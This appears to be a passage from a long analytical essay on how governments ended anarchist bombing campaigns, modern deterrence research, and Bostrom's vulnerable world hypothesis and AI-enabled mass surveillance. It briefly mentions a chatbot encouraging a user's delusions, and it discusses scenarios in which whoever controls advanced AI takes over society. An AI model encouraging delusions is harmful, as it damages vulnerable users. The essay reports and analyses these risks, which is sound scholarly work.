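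| Unions and strikes | Government often broke them up | Mostly tolerated | Legal unions, though troops sometimes shot strikers | Largest union movement in the world by 1900 | Weak unions and repeated crackdowns |
| Political inclusion | Few could vote; Socialist Party dissolved in 1894 | Socialists courted; nearly all men could vote from 1912 | Nearly all men could vote | Most men could vote | Nearly all men could vote, but party bosses rigged elections |
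| Publicity | Martyrs and prominent trials | Government played attacks down | Courts could ban trial reports | Free press, no executed anarchists to honour | Torture and executions became known abroad |
| Later violence | King killed in 1900 | A few isolated attacks | Bombings largely stopped | Very little | Repeated bombings; prime minister killed in 1912 |

Jensen thinks unions absorbed much of the anger that had led to bombings in France and Italy. By 1900, Britain's unions had more than twice as many members as Germany's and four times as many as France's. Émile Pouget saw the British unions first-hand after he fled to England in 1894. When he returned to France, he promoted anarcho-syndicalism, which sought to replace the state through unions and strikes instead of assassinations. But Britain was also easier to keep calm because it had popular leaders and stable institutions, and because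 many of its anarchists were refugees who could lose their safe haven if they attacked it.

Spain repressed its labour movement along with its bombers. After the Corpus Christi bombing of 1896, which killed twelve people by Jensen's count, the government declared martial law in Barcelona for six months. It broke up republican and socialist groups and badly damaged the Catalan unions. The anarchist union federation, the CNT, did not form until 1910–11 and at first had only 15,000 to 30,000 members. Prime Minister Canalejas cracked down on it and on the anarchist press before an anarchist killed him in 1912.

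Anarchist attacks in Spain stopped for more than five years after Angiolillo killed Prime Minister Cánovas in August 1897. Jensen gives some of the credit to police repression, but also mentions an economic recovery, new laws that favoured workers, shorter sentences for the surviving prisoners and the repeal of the 1896 anti-anarchist law. The attacks began again in January 1903.

### How strong is the evidence?

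Jensen concludes from these cases that good intelligence and professional bodyguards helped, and that heavy repression made matters worse. But he thinks economic, social and political change, together with the effort to play down the attacks, did most to end them.

The claim about repression has the most direct evidence, because some attackers explained their motives. Angiolillo, for instance, wanted revenge for the torture in Barcelona. Kassel, however, finds little sign that government measures either provoked anarchists or reduced their attacks. Angiolillo's motive and the chain of reprisals in Paris are hard to reconcile with the finding about provocation. Kassel's doubt that the measures reduced attacks is reasonable, since nobody knows how many would have occurred without them.

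France does not fit Jensen's explanation well. The bombings there largely stopped in the summer of 1894, just as parliament passed its harshest law against anarchists. The main union federation, the CGT, was founded a year later, so it cannot explain why the attacks stopped, though it may help explain why they did not resume. French governments did not treat strikers gently either. Troops killed four demonstrators at Villeneuve-Saint-Georges, near Paris, in July 1908, and no wave of bombings followed.

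The level of violence may also have shaped each government's response. Spain suffered the worst bombings of the 1890s, and its government was under pressure to take drastic action. Giolitti could stay calm because he faced few attacks. A country that changes its policy after an especially bad year will probably see fewer attacks the next year whatever it does. Some of Italy's most violent anarchists had also emigrated, including Galleani, whose followers later bombed American cities.

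Four countries are too few to separate all these causes. Italy after 1900 had better policing, more freedom for unions, less publicity for attackers and a growing economy at the same time. The combination probably helped, but Jensen's ranking of the causes is a historian's judgement, and nobody can test it by removing one of them.

### After the First World War

Later events weaken the idea that Giolitti had found a lasting solution. In March 1921, an anarchist bomb at the Diana theatre in Milan killed 21 people and injured 172. Giolitti was prime minister again at the time, although Jensen dates the attack to 1923. The bombers were protesting the detention of Malatesta, whom the authorities had held for months without trial. Their motive supports Jensen's view of repression, but the attack also suggests that Giolitti's methods worked less well in a country close to civil war.

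Spain's experience raises doubts about whether unions reduced violence by giving workers another outlet for their anger. By 1919 the CNT represented hundreds of thousands of workers, and the worst violence in Barcelona came after it had grown. Employers and the army backed gunmen who murdered union leaders, including many moderates, and anarchist gunmen killed employers and officials in return. By one count, more than 700 people were killed between 1919 and 1923, including Prime Minister Eduardo Dato. A large union could redirect workers' anger only if employers were willing to bargain with it.

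Dictatorships then crushed the anarchists in Russia, Italy and Spain. After an attempt on Mussolini's life in October 1926, his government banned the opposition parties and brought back the death penalty for attempts to kill him. Firing squads shot two anarchists, Michele Schirru in 1931 and Angelo Sbardellotto in 1932, for planning to kill him, although neither had tried. Anarchists hated these dictatorships more than the prewar governments they had attacked, but they were seldom able to attack the dictatorships.

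Extreme repression can stop attacks, contrary to Jensen's statement that heavy-handed repression only made them worse. The governments of the 1890s angered people but left them able to retaliate. Exiles could publish accounts of torture in Paris and London, and a man like Angiolillo could still buy a pistol and travel by train. Mussolini and Franco left their opponents, and everyone else, far less freedom. After winning the Spanish civil war in 1939, Franco's regime executed tens of thousands of people, far more than the roughly 160 deaths outside Russia that Jensen's lower count attributes to anarchists before 1914.

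Anarchist violence also faded after the mid-1920s in countries that remained democracies, such as France and the United States. Prosperity had returned, and communism now attracted many people who might once have become anarchists. Dictatorship therefore probably does not fully explain the decline even in the countries that became dictatorships.

### Research on deterrence and backlash

Social scientists have studied the same question in more recent groups. They call it deterrence when punishment reduces attacks and backlash when it increases them.

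Daxecker and Hess (2012), in *Repression Hurts*, followed 539 terrorist groups in 85 countries from 1976 to 2006. They scored each country's repression from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning terror against the whole population, and its democracy from −10 to 10. They then estimated each group's hazard, roughly its chance of ending in a given year if it had survived until then. In simplified form, their model is:

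h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(aR + bD + cRD + other factors)

Here h₀(t) is the underlying hazard, R is repression and D is democracy. The other factors include the group's size and ideology and the country's wealth. One more point of repression multiplies the hazard by exp(a + cD), so the effect of repression can differ between democracies and dictatorships. Daxecker and Hess found that repression prolonged terrorist campaigns in democracies and shortened them under authoritarian rule.

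One suggested explanation is that people in a democracy expect the government to respect their rights. When it doesn't, some stop helping the police and some join the group it is fighting. A dictatorship has less goodwill to lose and can suppress news of what it does.

Daxecker and Hess's finding fits Mussolini's Italy well, but it does not clearly predict the outcome in 1890s Spain, which held elections but rigged them. In their study, as in the historical comparison, cause and effect are hard to separate, because a long terrorist campaign can make a government more repressive. They also could not distinguish arrests of actual terrorists from punishment of whole communities, because no worldwide data separated the two.

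Smaller studies suggest that it matters a great deal whether punishment is tied to an attacker. *Increased severity of punishment for attacks deters VEOs* (2012) is a review of research on violent extremist organisations (VEOs) by START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. It describes a study of Israel's demolition of Palestinian houses, which found that suicide attacks fell after Israel destroyed the homes of bombers or their direct accomplices, but rose after demolitions unconnected with any attacker. A fall in attacks does not make such punishment just, since a bomber's family loses its home too. Another Israeli study found that arrests reduced attacks while targeted killings did not.

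Most of the research that START reviewed suggests that repression leads to backlash or a change of tactics, but there are exceptions. One researcher found that insurgent attacks in Chechnya fell after indiscriminate Russian violence. A study of Iran around the 1979 revolution found that repression reduced protest at first and increased it later, so the policy would have looked successful after a few weeks. In the United States, tougher anti-terrorism laws in 1984 had no measurable effect, but metal detectors at airports did.

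The criminologists Gary LaFree, Laura Dugan and Raven Korte examined six British measures against republican violence in Northern Ireland. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance, three were followed by a higher risk of attacks and two made no difference. Only Operation Motorman seemed to deter attacks. It used more than 30,000 troops, so the result does not support a simple rule that milder measures work better.

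Conciliation can also reduce violence. *Moving Beyond Deterrence* (Dugan and Chenoweth, 2012) found that purely repressive Israeli actions were never followed by fewer Palestinian attacks and were sometimes followed by more, while conciliatory actions were often followed by fewer. During the first intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, and the calmer years after it, a small number of concessions was followed by more attacks, and attacks declined only as concessions became more frequent. Spain's reforms after 1897 may have been too few and too brief to have a lasting effect.

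Some modern evidence supports Giolitti's reticence. *Terrorists Answer Verbal Attacks with Violence* (Kinne, Iliev and Bet Younadam, 2025) examined six years of data, mainly on the Islamic State, and found that the group tended to attack more civilians after governments denounced or threatened it. But governments may speak out most when they already expect an attack, and an organisation that follows the news may react differently from a lone anarchist. President Theodore Roosevelt compared anarchists to pirates and slave traders in 1901, and no anarchist attacked him. He did little to repress them, which may have mattered more than what he said.

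### Grievances that AI may create

Most research on AI and terrorism is about how violent people might use the technology. In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage argued that AI may also give people new reasons for violence, whether or not they use it. It can put them out of work, help states watch or kill people, and harm individuals directly, for instance when a chatbot encourages someone's delusions.

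Veilleux-Lepage thinks AI makes these harms unusually hard to blame on anyone. An algorithm may reject a woman's claim for benefits even though its designers have never heard of her and no official made the decision. He calls this an accountability gap. He fears that people who cannot find whoever is responsible will attack someone they can find, such as an executive, a local councillor or the staff of a data centre. The danger grows if AI changes society faster than courts, regulators and welfare systems can adapt.

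His remedies are human oversight of important decisions, a named person who answers for each system, and a practical way to appeal. They resemble the social policy of Giolitti's government more than its policing. Unions may be less help this time, because a strike works when the employer needs the workers, and workers replaced by a model have no labour to withhold. They would have to rely more on elections, courts and planning hearings.

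Veilleux-Lepage offers this argument as a theory and does not claim to have tested it. He accepts that hundreds of millions of people may have such grievances while only a handful have attacked anyone. One of his historical parallels is the Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed nearly 1,000 knitting frames in three months of 1811. Such violence seems to have receded where regulation and welfare later improved, though he notes that historians disagree about this. But Parliament also made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and 17 men were hanged at York the following January. It is therefore hard to attribute the Luddites' defeat to one cause, and the same is true of the decline of anarchist bombing.

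Giolitti's policy of limiting publicity would be harder to copy today. Prosecutors allege that in April 2026 a warehouse worker in Ontario, California, filmed himself setting fire to his workplace and complained to his Instagram followers about his pay. The fire caused an estimated $500 million in damage. A government could not have kept that footage from the public by speaking to a few editors. Governments and news organisations can still avoid repeating an attacker's manifesto or exaggerating his importance.

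### Attackers whom reform may not reach

Social reform works on large groups, but an attack may need only one person. D'Alba shot at the king after more than a decade of Giolitti's reforms. Czolgosz had both public and private motives. A Cleveland wire mill had fired and blacklisted him after a strike in 1893, but he also seems to have believed, wrongly, that he was dying of syphilis. Better labour laws might have helped him as a worker without changing his mind about the attack, since he thought he had little time left. Jensen doubts that any police force could have identified either man in advance.

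Fair treatment may still help the police hear about such people from relatives, neighbours and workmates. Daxecker and Hess cite American and British surveys in which Muslims who believed that Muslims faced discrimination were less willing to report a threat. Someone who expects the police to arrest a whole family or political club has a strong reason to keep quiet about one worrying member.

Political and labor rights are less likely to deter criminals who want money, like the Barcelona informer Joan Rull. The Bonnot gang, anarchists who robbed banks and killed several people in France in 1911 and 1912, operated in a country with legal unions and votes for nearly all men. Similarly, giving workers a better way to appeal against an algorithm will not stop a ransomware gang that uses AI to break into hospitals. Backups that let a hospital refuse to pay, and police who can seize the gang's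 money, are more likely to affect the gang's decisions.

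## The argument for far stronger policing if one person could kill millions

Governments in the 1890s survived even though police missed many anarchist plots and assassins killed several rulers. By Jensen's lower count, anarchists killed at least 160 people outside Russia between 1880 and 1914, and the worst bombs killed only about twenty each. Italy could try one policy for a decade, see that it was working badly and change to another.

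In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom concludes that if a single failure could kill millions, states would need far more surveillance than any state has ever had, and a way to make other states do the same.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck.

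Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, and only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Bostrom imagines a world where a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery were enough, a scenario he calls "easy nukes".

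In this scenario Szilard would have wanted to keep his discovery secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. The secret would also become harder to keep as more physicists learned it. If 100 knew and each had a 3% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.97^100, or about 95%. A government could close physics departments, but people would wonder why, and if it tried to confiscate glass and batteries, it would never find them all. Bostrom expects that people would destroy many cities out of hatred, greed or curiosity, and that governments would turn to house raids, paid informers and summary executions. He calls this the optimistic version, and in the pessimistic one law and order break down entirely.

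The vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, now about 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The semi-anarchic default condition has three features:

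- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something that over 99% of the population strongly opposes.
- **Limited global governance.** Nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Most people and governments pursue ordinary interests such as money, power and comfort, but a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

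The hypothesis also covers wars, environmental damage and scientific accidents, but "easy nukes" is the case closest to dynamite. Its danger depends on how easy an attack is and how much harm it does. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, civilisation would probably survive. If the same effort produced a disease that killed billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably fall within a few years.

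### Why Bostrom turns to surveillance

Bostrom considers milder responses and finds that each fails in some cases. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Controls on materials work only if the materials are uncommon. Stopping all research would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing especially dangerous work and speeding up protective work, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks.

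Changing people's motives would also help less than one might expect. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose the number could be anything from one to a million, with each of the six tenfold ranges equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers covers only 0.3 of one range, since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, so the chance of devastation falls by 0.3/6, or five percentage points.

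The remaining option is interception, for which Bostrom describes a system with a deliberately Orwellian name, the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. Software blurs intimate body parts, and both people and AI watch the officers for abuse. If the cost fell to about $140 per person a year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1% of world output.

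Surveillance in one country would not be enough if an attacker elsewhere could start a pandemic. A state that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protected their privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom therefore adds global governance strong enough to compel such a state to act.

Bostrom also doubts that governments could wait until the danger was obvious. Building the system would take years, while a dangerous discovery might give them only hours or days of warning. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would mean "turnkey totalitarianism", a complete system of control that a later ruler could switch on.

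### What Bostrom does not claim

Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The strength of the case for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and he does not decide whether that case outweighs the case against it. A commenter on the online essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* complains that critics often miss these conditions.

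He says little about the drawbacks because he thinks they are well known, and warns that this does not mean they are minor. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who thought everything they said was being recorded might become cautious and conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, there might be no other country left to show that something better was possible.

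The argument also supports only the power to stop acts that nearly everyone opposes, not using the cameras against dissent or petty crime. But it does not require that power to be legitimate. Bostrom notes that a single superpower strong enough to impose the system on everyone else would be enough for his hypothesis.

### How many attacks a state would have to stop

Simple arithmetic shows why he sets such a high standard. Suppose people make A attempts at mass murder each year, and that something stops a share q of them. It could be the police, a supplier who refuses an order, or the attacker's own incompetence. The average number of successes per year is:

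A(1 − q)

Ten attempts a year add up to 1,000 per century, so if a society will tolerate only one success per century, 99.9% of attempts must fail. The required failure rate would be 99% with one attempt a year and 99.99% with 100. Even a state that kept successful attacks to an average of one per century would have about a 10% chance of at least one in any given decade.

The number of deaths per successful attack matters just as much. If each successful attack kills D people, the average number of deaths per year is A(1 − q)D. Jensen's lower count for the anarchists averages slightly under five deaths a year. To keep the average at five, a share q = 1 − 5/(AD) of attempts would have to fail. The table shows this share.

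| Deaths per success | 1 attempt a year | 10 attempts a year | 100 attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 50% | 95% |
| 20, as at the Liceu | 75% | 97.5% | 99.75% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.995% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9995% | 99.99995% | 99.999995% |

With ten attempts a year and one death per success, half the attackers could succeed without exceeding the anarchist toll. If each success killed a million people, staying within that toll would allow only one attempt in two million to succeed, or one successful attack every 200,000 years. Tolerating one per century would mean an average of 10,000 deaths a year, about 2,000 times the anarchist toll. Most years would still pass without a successful attack, so a government could easily believe its policing was adequate when it had only been lucky.

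A state could not check its success rate in time either. To be 95% confident that at least 99.9% of attempts fail, it would need to see about 3,000 fail in a row, which would take about 300 years at ten attempts a year.

The number of attempts depends on how many people are both able and willing. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is willing and cannot be deterred, which is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If only 100,000 specialists could carry out the attack, and they were no more violent than anyone else, the expected number of willing attackers would fall to 0.1. The one-in-a-million rate is Bostrom's assumption, but the comparison shows how much depends on whether a dangerous skill stays rare.

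### Between a despotic state and a powerless one

In Bostrom's argument, the main danger is too little state power. The economist Samuel Hammond thinks AI could leave states with too much power or too little. His essay series *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) begins with a thought experiment in which everyone suddenly gets cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could give up on privacy, line their walls and underwear with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everyone's glasses. They could not just agree not to use the glasses, because each person would gain by cheating.

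Hammond thinks societies will face the same choices with AI, and that a few attackers could determine which one they make. After nineteen hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States fortified its airports and expanded surveillance, which he considers an overreaction. Over the next twelve months, fear of flying may have caused an estimated 1,600 extra deaths on the roads. The fear of terrorism later faded, but the security measures stayed, and officials have used some of them against domestic threats.

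Hammond's second essay explains why free governments might instead grow weaker. Constitutions limit how they can use AI, while private companies face fewer limits and adopt it faster. He expects that governments will be tempted to clamp down "in a totalitarian fashion" once they see AI as a threat to their authority. He also cites a study that found the American federal bureaucracy grew between 1817 and 1905 as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to supervise. AI would make supervision much easier.

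In the third essay, governments adapt too slowly and private groups take over security. Neighbourhoods buy drones and share face-recognition cameras. By the 2040s, private cities scan every vehicle at the entrance and test their sewage for engineered pathogens, while people outside have little protection. Residents of these cities avoid a surveillance state, but only by paying for private surveillance on a smaller scale. Hammond calls this scenario informed speculation.

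*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) develops the argument using economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea of the "narrow corridor". Liberty survives in the corridor, where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. It lies between a "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, and an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to keep order or protect rights. The corridor is narrow because both the state and its rivals keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly strengthen one of them.

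Bullock and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They warn that it could push a state towards despotism by making law enforcement almost free. Many laws are tolerable only because police overlook minor breaches. In 2022 Tesla had to recall its self-driving software because the cars rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, as human drivers often do. If AI monitored every street camera, governments could hold people to the same standard.

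AI could also replace officials who might refuse an order. Bullock and colleagues warn that automated agencies could leave very few people making decisions. If an automated system had approved deportation warrants, there would have been no official like Louis Post to cancel them.

The same technology could also make a state powerless, by letting people hide money, invent identities and make their affairs too complicated for any inspector to follow. Bullock and colleagues propose human oversight of automated decisions, privacy tools that let an agency check one fact about a person without seeing the rest of the record, and clear rules for when the agency may see more.

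Their argument is a theory, and a theory that predicts danger in both directions is hard to disprove. The two dangers can also occur together, because a government can be too weak to find an attacker and still strong enough to terrorise everyone else. Spain tortured prisoners after the Corpus Christi bombing, but this never established who threw the bomb.

### Hanson's doubts about the trend

In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson admires Bostrom's work but doubts the claim, common in the technology industry, that small groups can do more and more damage. He had never seen data showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poisons, germs or hacking.

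Hanson quotes two writers who had looked for a rise in how many people one person can kill. Kevin Kelly argued in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. This is more plausible than it sounds, since anyone with a torch could then burn down a crowded wooden building. Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks, compared weapons using an index of their theoretical killing power. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but the Kalashnikov rifle and nuclear weapons scored about the same per dollar. The heavier weapons also needed large support teams.

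A few hand-picked attacks by small groups suggest a rising death toll: about twenty people at the Liceu in 1893, at least thirty in Wall Street in 1920, 168 in Oklahoma City in 1995 and nearly 3,000 in September 2001. No small group has matched the 2001 toll since, and the hijackers relied on airliners that other people had built, not on a new weapon. A commenter on Hanson's post made a related point, that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to develop. Neither does someone who downloads a published AI model, so cost may be a poor guide to what a small group can do.

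Hanson's objection is strong against anyone who says the trend is already visible, but weaker against Bostrom, whose hypothesis is about a sudden discovery. Past trends might not predict such a discovery, just as a century of data on explosives would not have predicted the atomic bomb.

### Several weak barriers instead of one strong one

An attack can fail at several points, so no single measure has to stop 99.9% of attempts. Suppose suppliers of DNA and AI turn away nine in ten would-be attackers, technical difficulties defeat nine in ten of the rest, and police catch nine in ten of those who remain. With ten attempts a year, 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 would succeed annually, or one per century on average.

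This holds only if the barriers are independent. If one attempt in ten came from a group skilled enough to get past all three, there would be about one success a year, a hundred times as many as with independent barriers. Aum Shinrikyo had money, scientists and secrecy, and a similar group in the future might also be more competent.

Bostrom recommends starting with partial measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment, vetting staff, protecting whistleblowers and checking the customers of biotechnology suppliers. He would rather have a few closely watched companies make DNA to order than let anyone buy a DNA synthesizer. He also mentions a limited panopticon in which only people on a list of "individuals of heightened concern" would wear the tags. Like Italy's forced residence, this could restrict people no court had convicted.

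He replies to those who would stop there that each partial measure protects against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while. That is a fair reply if the next dangerous technology could be of any kind. But if the main worry is engineered disease, measures aimed at biology cover most of the danger, and the resilience measures that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would reduce deaths from any attack that got through.

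In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Milan Ćirković objects that Bostrom treats invention as too random. He proposes mapping possible technologies in advance, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, so that researchers can avoid the dangerous branches. He points out that a good mechanic can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. But a map that helped governments identify dangerous technologies could help attackers find them too, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can itself spread dangerous information.

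### If the system falls into the wrong hands

Small yearly risks add up for surveillance as well as for attacks. If a universal surveillance system has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of falling under the control of someone who wants to rule permanently, the chance that this happens at least once in a century is about 10%. A government that demands 99.9% reliability against attackers should hold its own institutions to a similar standard, and few constitutions have lasted long enough to show that they meet it.

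Such a tyranny could also be harder to end than earlier ones. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, any of whom could refuse orders or change sides. Bostrom notes that a centralised AI police force might reliably suppress any resistance. Exile would offer no escape if the system covered the world. Fernando Tarrida del Mármol exposed the torture at Montjuïc by publishing in Paris, where Spanish police had no authority.

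Bostrom replies first that engineers could design the system so that several independent bodies had to approve its use and each saw only the information it needed. He concedes that such a design might have flaws, and that other states might copy the cameras without the safeguards. His second reply is that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He is right to worry about laws made in a crisis. The British Parliament passed the Explosive Substances Act in a day, and the French deputies also passed their first law of 1893 within a day. But powers built in calm times can also be extended to new targets. The Special Branch began as a small unit against Fenian bombers and went on to watch suffragettes.

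Ćirković adds that oppressive surveillance could create the attackers it was meant to catch. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect" after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death. Angiolillo, who killed a prime minister to avenge tortured prisoners, is a real case of repression provoking an attack. If harsher policing raised the share of attacks that fail from 99% to 99.9% but made ten times as many people attempt one, just as many attacks would succeed. Ćirković therefore recommends limiting totalitarian movements and drawing people away from violent ideologies. By Bostrom's reasoning, that would not be enough on its own, though it would leave fewer attackers for every other barrier to stop.

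Global governance could take forms other than a single world government with these powers. Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, describe political scientist Daniel Deudney's proposal for a federal arrangement in which several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use weapons of mass destruction. They argue that a world system of this general kind would lower the risk of human extinction, mainly by preventing wars and arms races between great powers. Such a system would do much less to stop a lone attacker.

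### Acting on an uncertain threat

How much policing this argument justifies depends on how often people would attempt such attacks, which nobody knows. A society that tolerated one success per century would need 99.9% of attempts to kill a million people to fail if there were ten a year, but would need no extra policing if there were only one a century. These rates differ by a factor of 1,000, and experts could reasonably disagree about which is closer to the truth.

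Hanson warns that "bad cases make bad law". Lawyers avoid basing general rules on extreme cases, and he thinks policy for the future should be equally careful. For every unlikely disaster that more government would prevent, someone can describe one that more government would cause. Jebari and Adler think terrorist attacks alone are unlikely to threaten human extinction, though an attack could still kill a great many people.

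The case for preparing early is stronger if technology is about to advance faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, argues that AI systems doing research could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. New weapons might then arrive faster than governments could respond. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought a decision within 24 hours would have been much riskier.

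But MacAskill and Moorhouse also list among the main dangers that whoever controls the most advanced AI could take over society. They suggest spreading data centres across democratic countries and giving many groups access to powerful models, which conflicts with keeping dangerous abilities away from attackers. Letting many organisations use hosted models, without publishing the weights, would be a partial compromise.

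### Which premises the evidence on AI supports

Two of the three features of Bostrom's default condition describe the world today. Police cannot reliably stop small groups, and AI companies could not keep Boko Haram's trained users off their chatbots. No authority can make states cooperate on AI, and neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. The evidence partly supports the third feature. Aum Shinrikyo shows that some groups want mass death, but nobody has measured how many people would destroy a city or start a pandemic if it were easy.

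The most important premise, that some technology makes mass killing easy, has much less support. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than those without it, though the trial was small and the models are now old. MacAskill and Moorhouse forecast that AI-driven research will make engineered pathogens cheaper and easier to produce. AI has already made it much easier to find flaws in software, but nobody has used those flaws to kill thousands of people.

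There is also no good evidence that only universal surveillance would work. Someone who wants to make a virus still needs DNA, equipment and practice, and governments have not yet made even the screening of DNA orders compulsory everywhere. AI makes Bostrom's panopticon more feasible than it was in 2019, because models can now interpret speech and video at a scale no police force could match. This supports his claim that states could build such a system, and the fear of what they would do with it, but it does not show that the system could stop 99.9% of attacks.

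The case for much closer monitoring of biology would become urgent if new evidence showed that novices with AI could complete every step of making a dangerous virus, using materials anyone can buy. Researchers can safely test parts of that process with harmless organisms, as the 2025 trial did, but they have no comparable way to test whether a government that could watch everyone would give up that power once the danger had passed.
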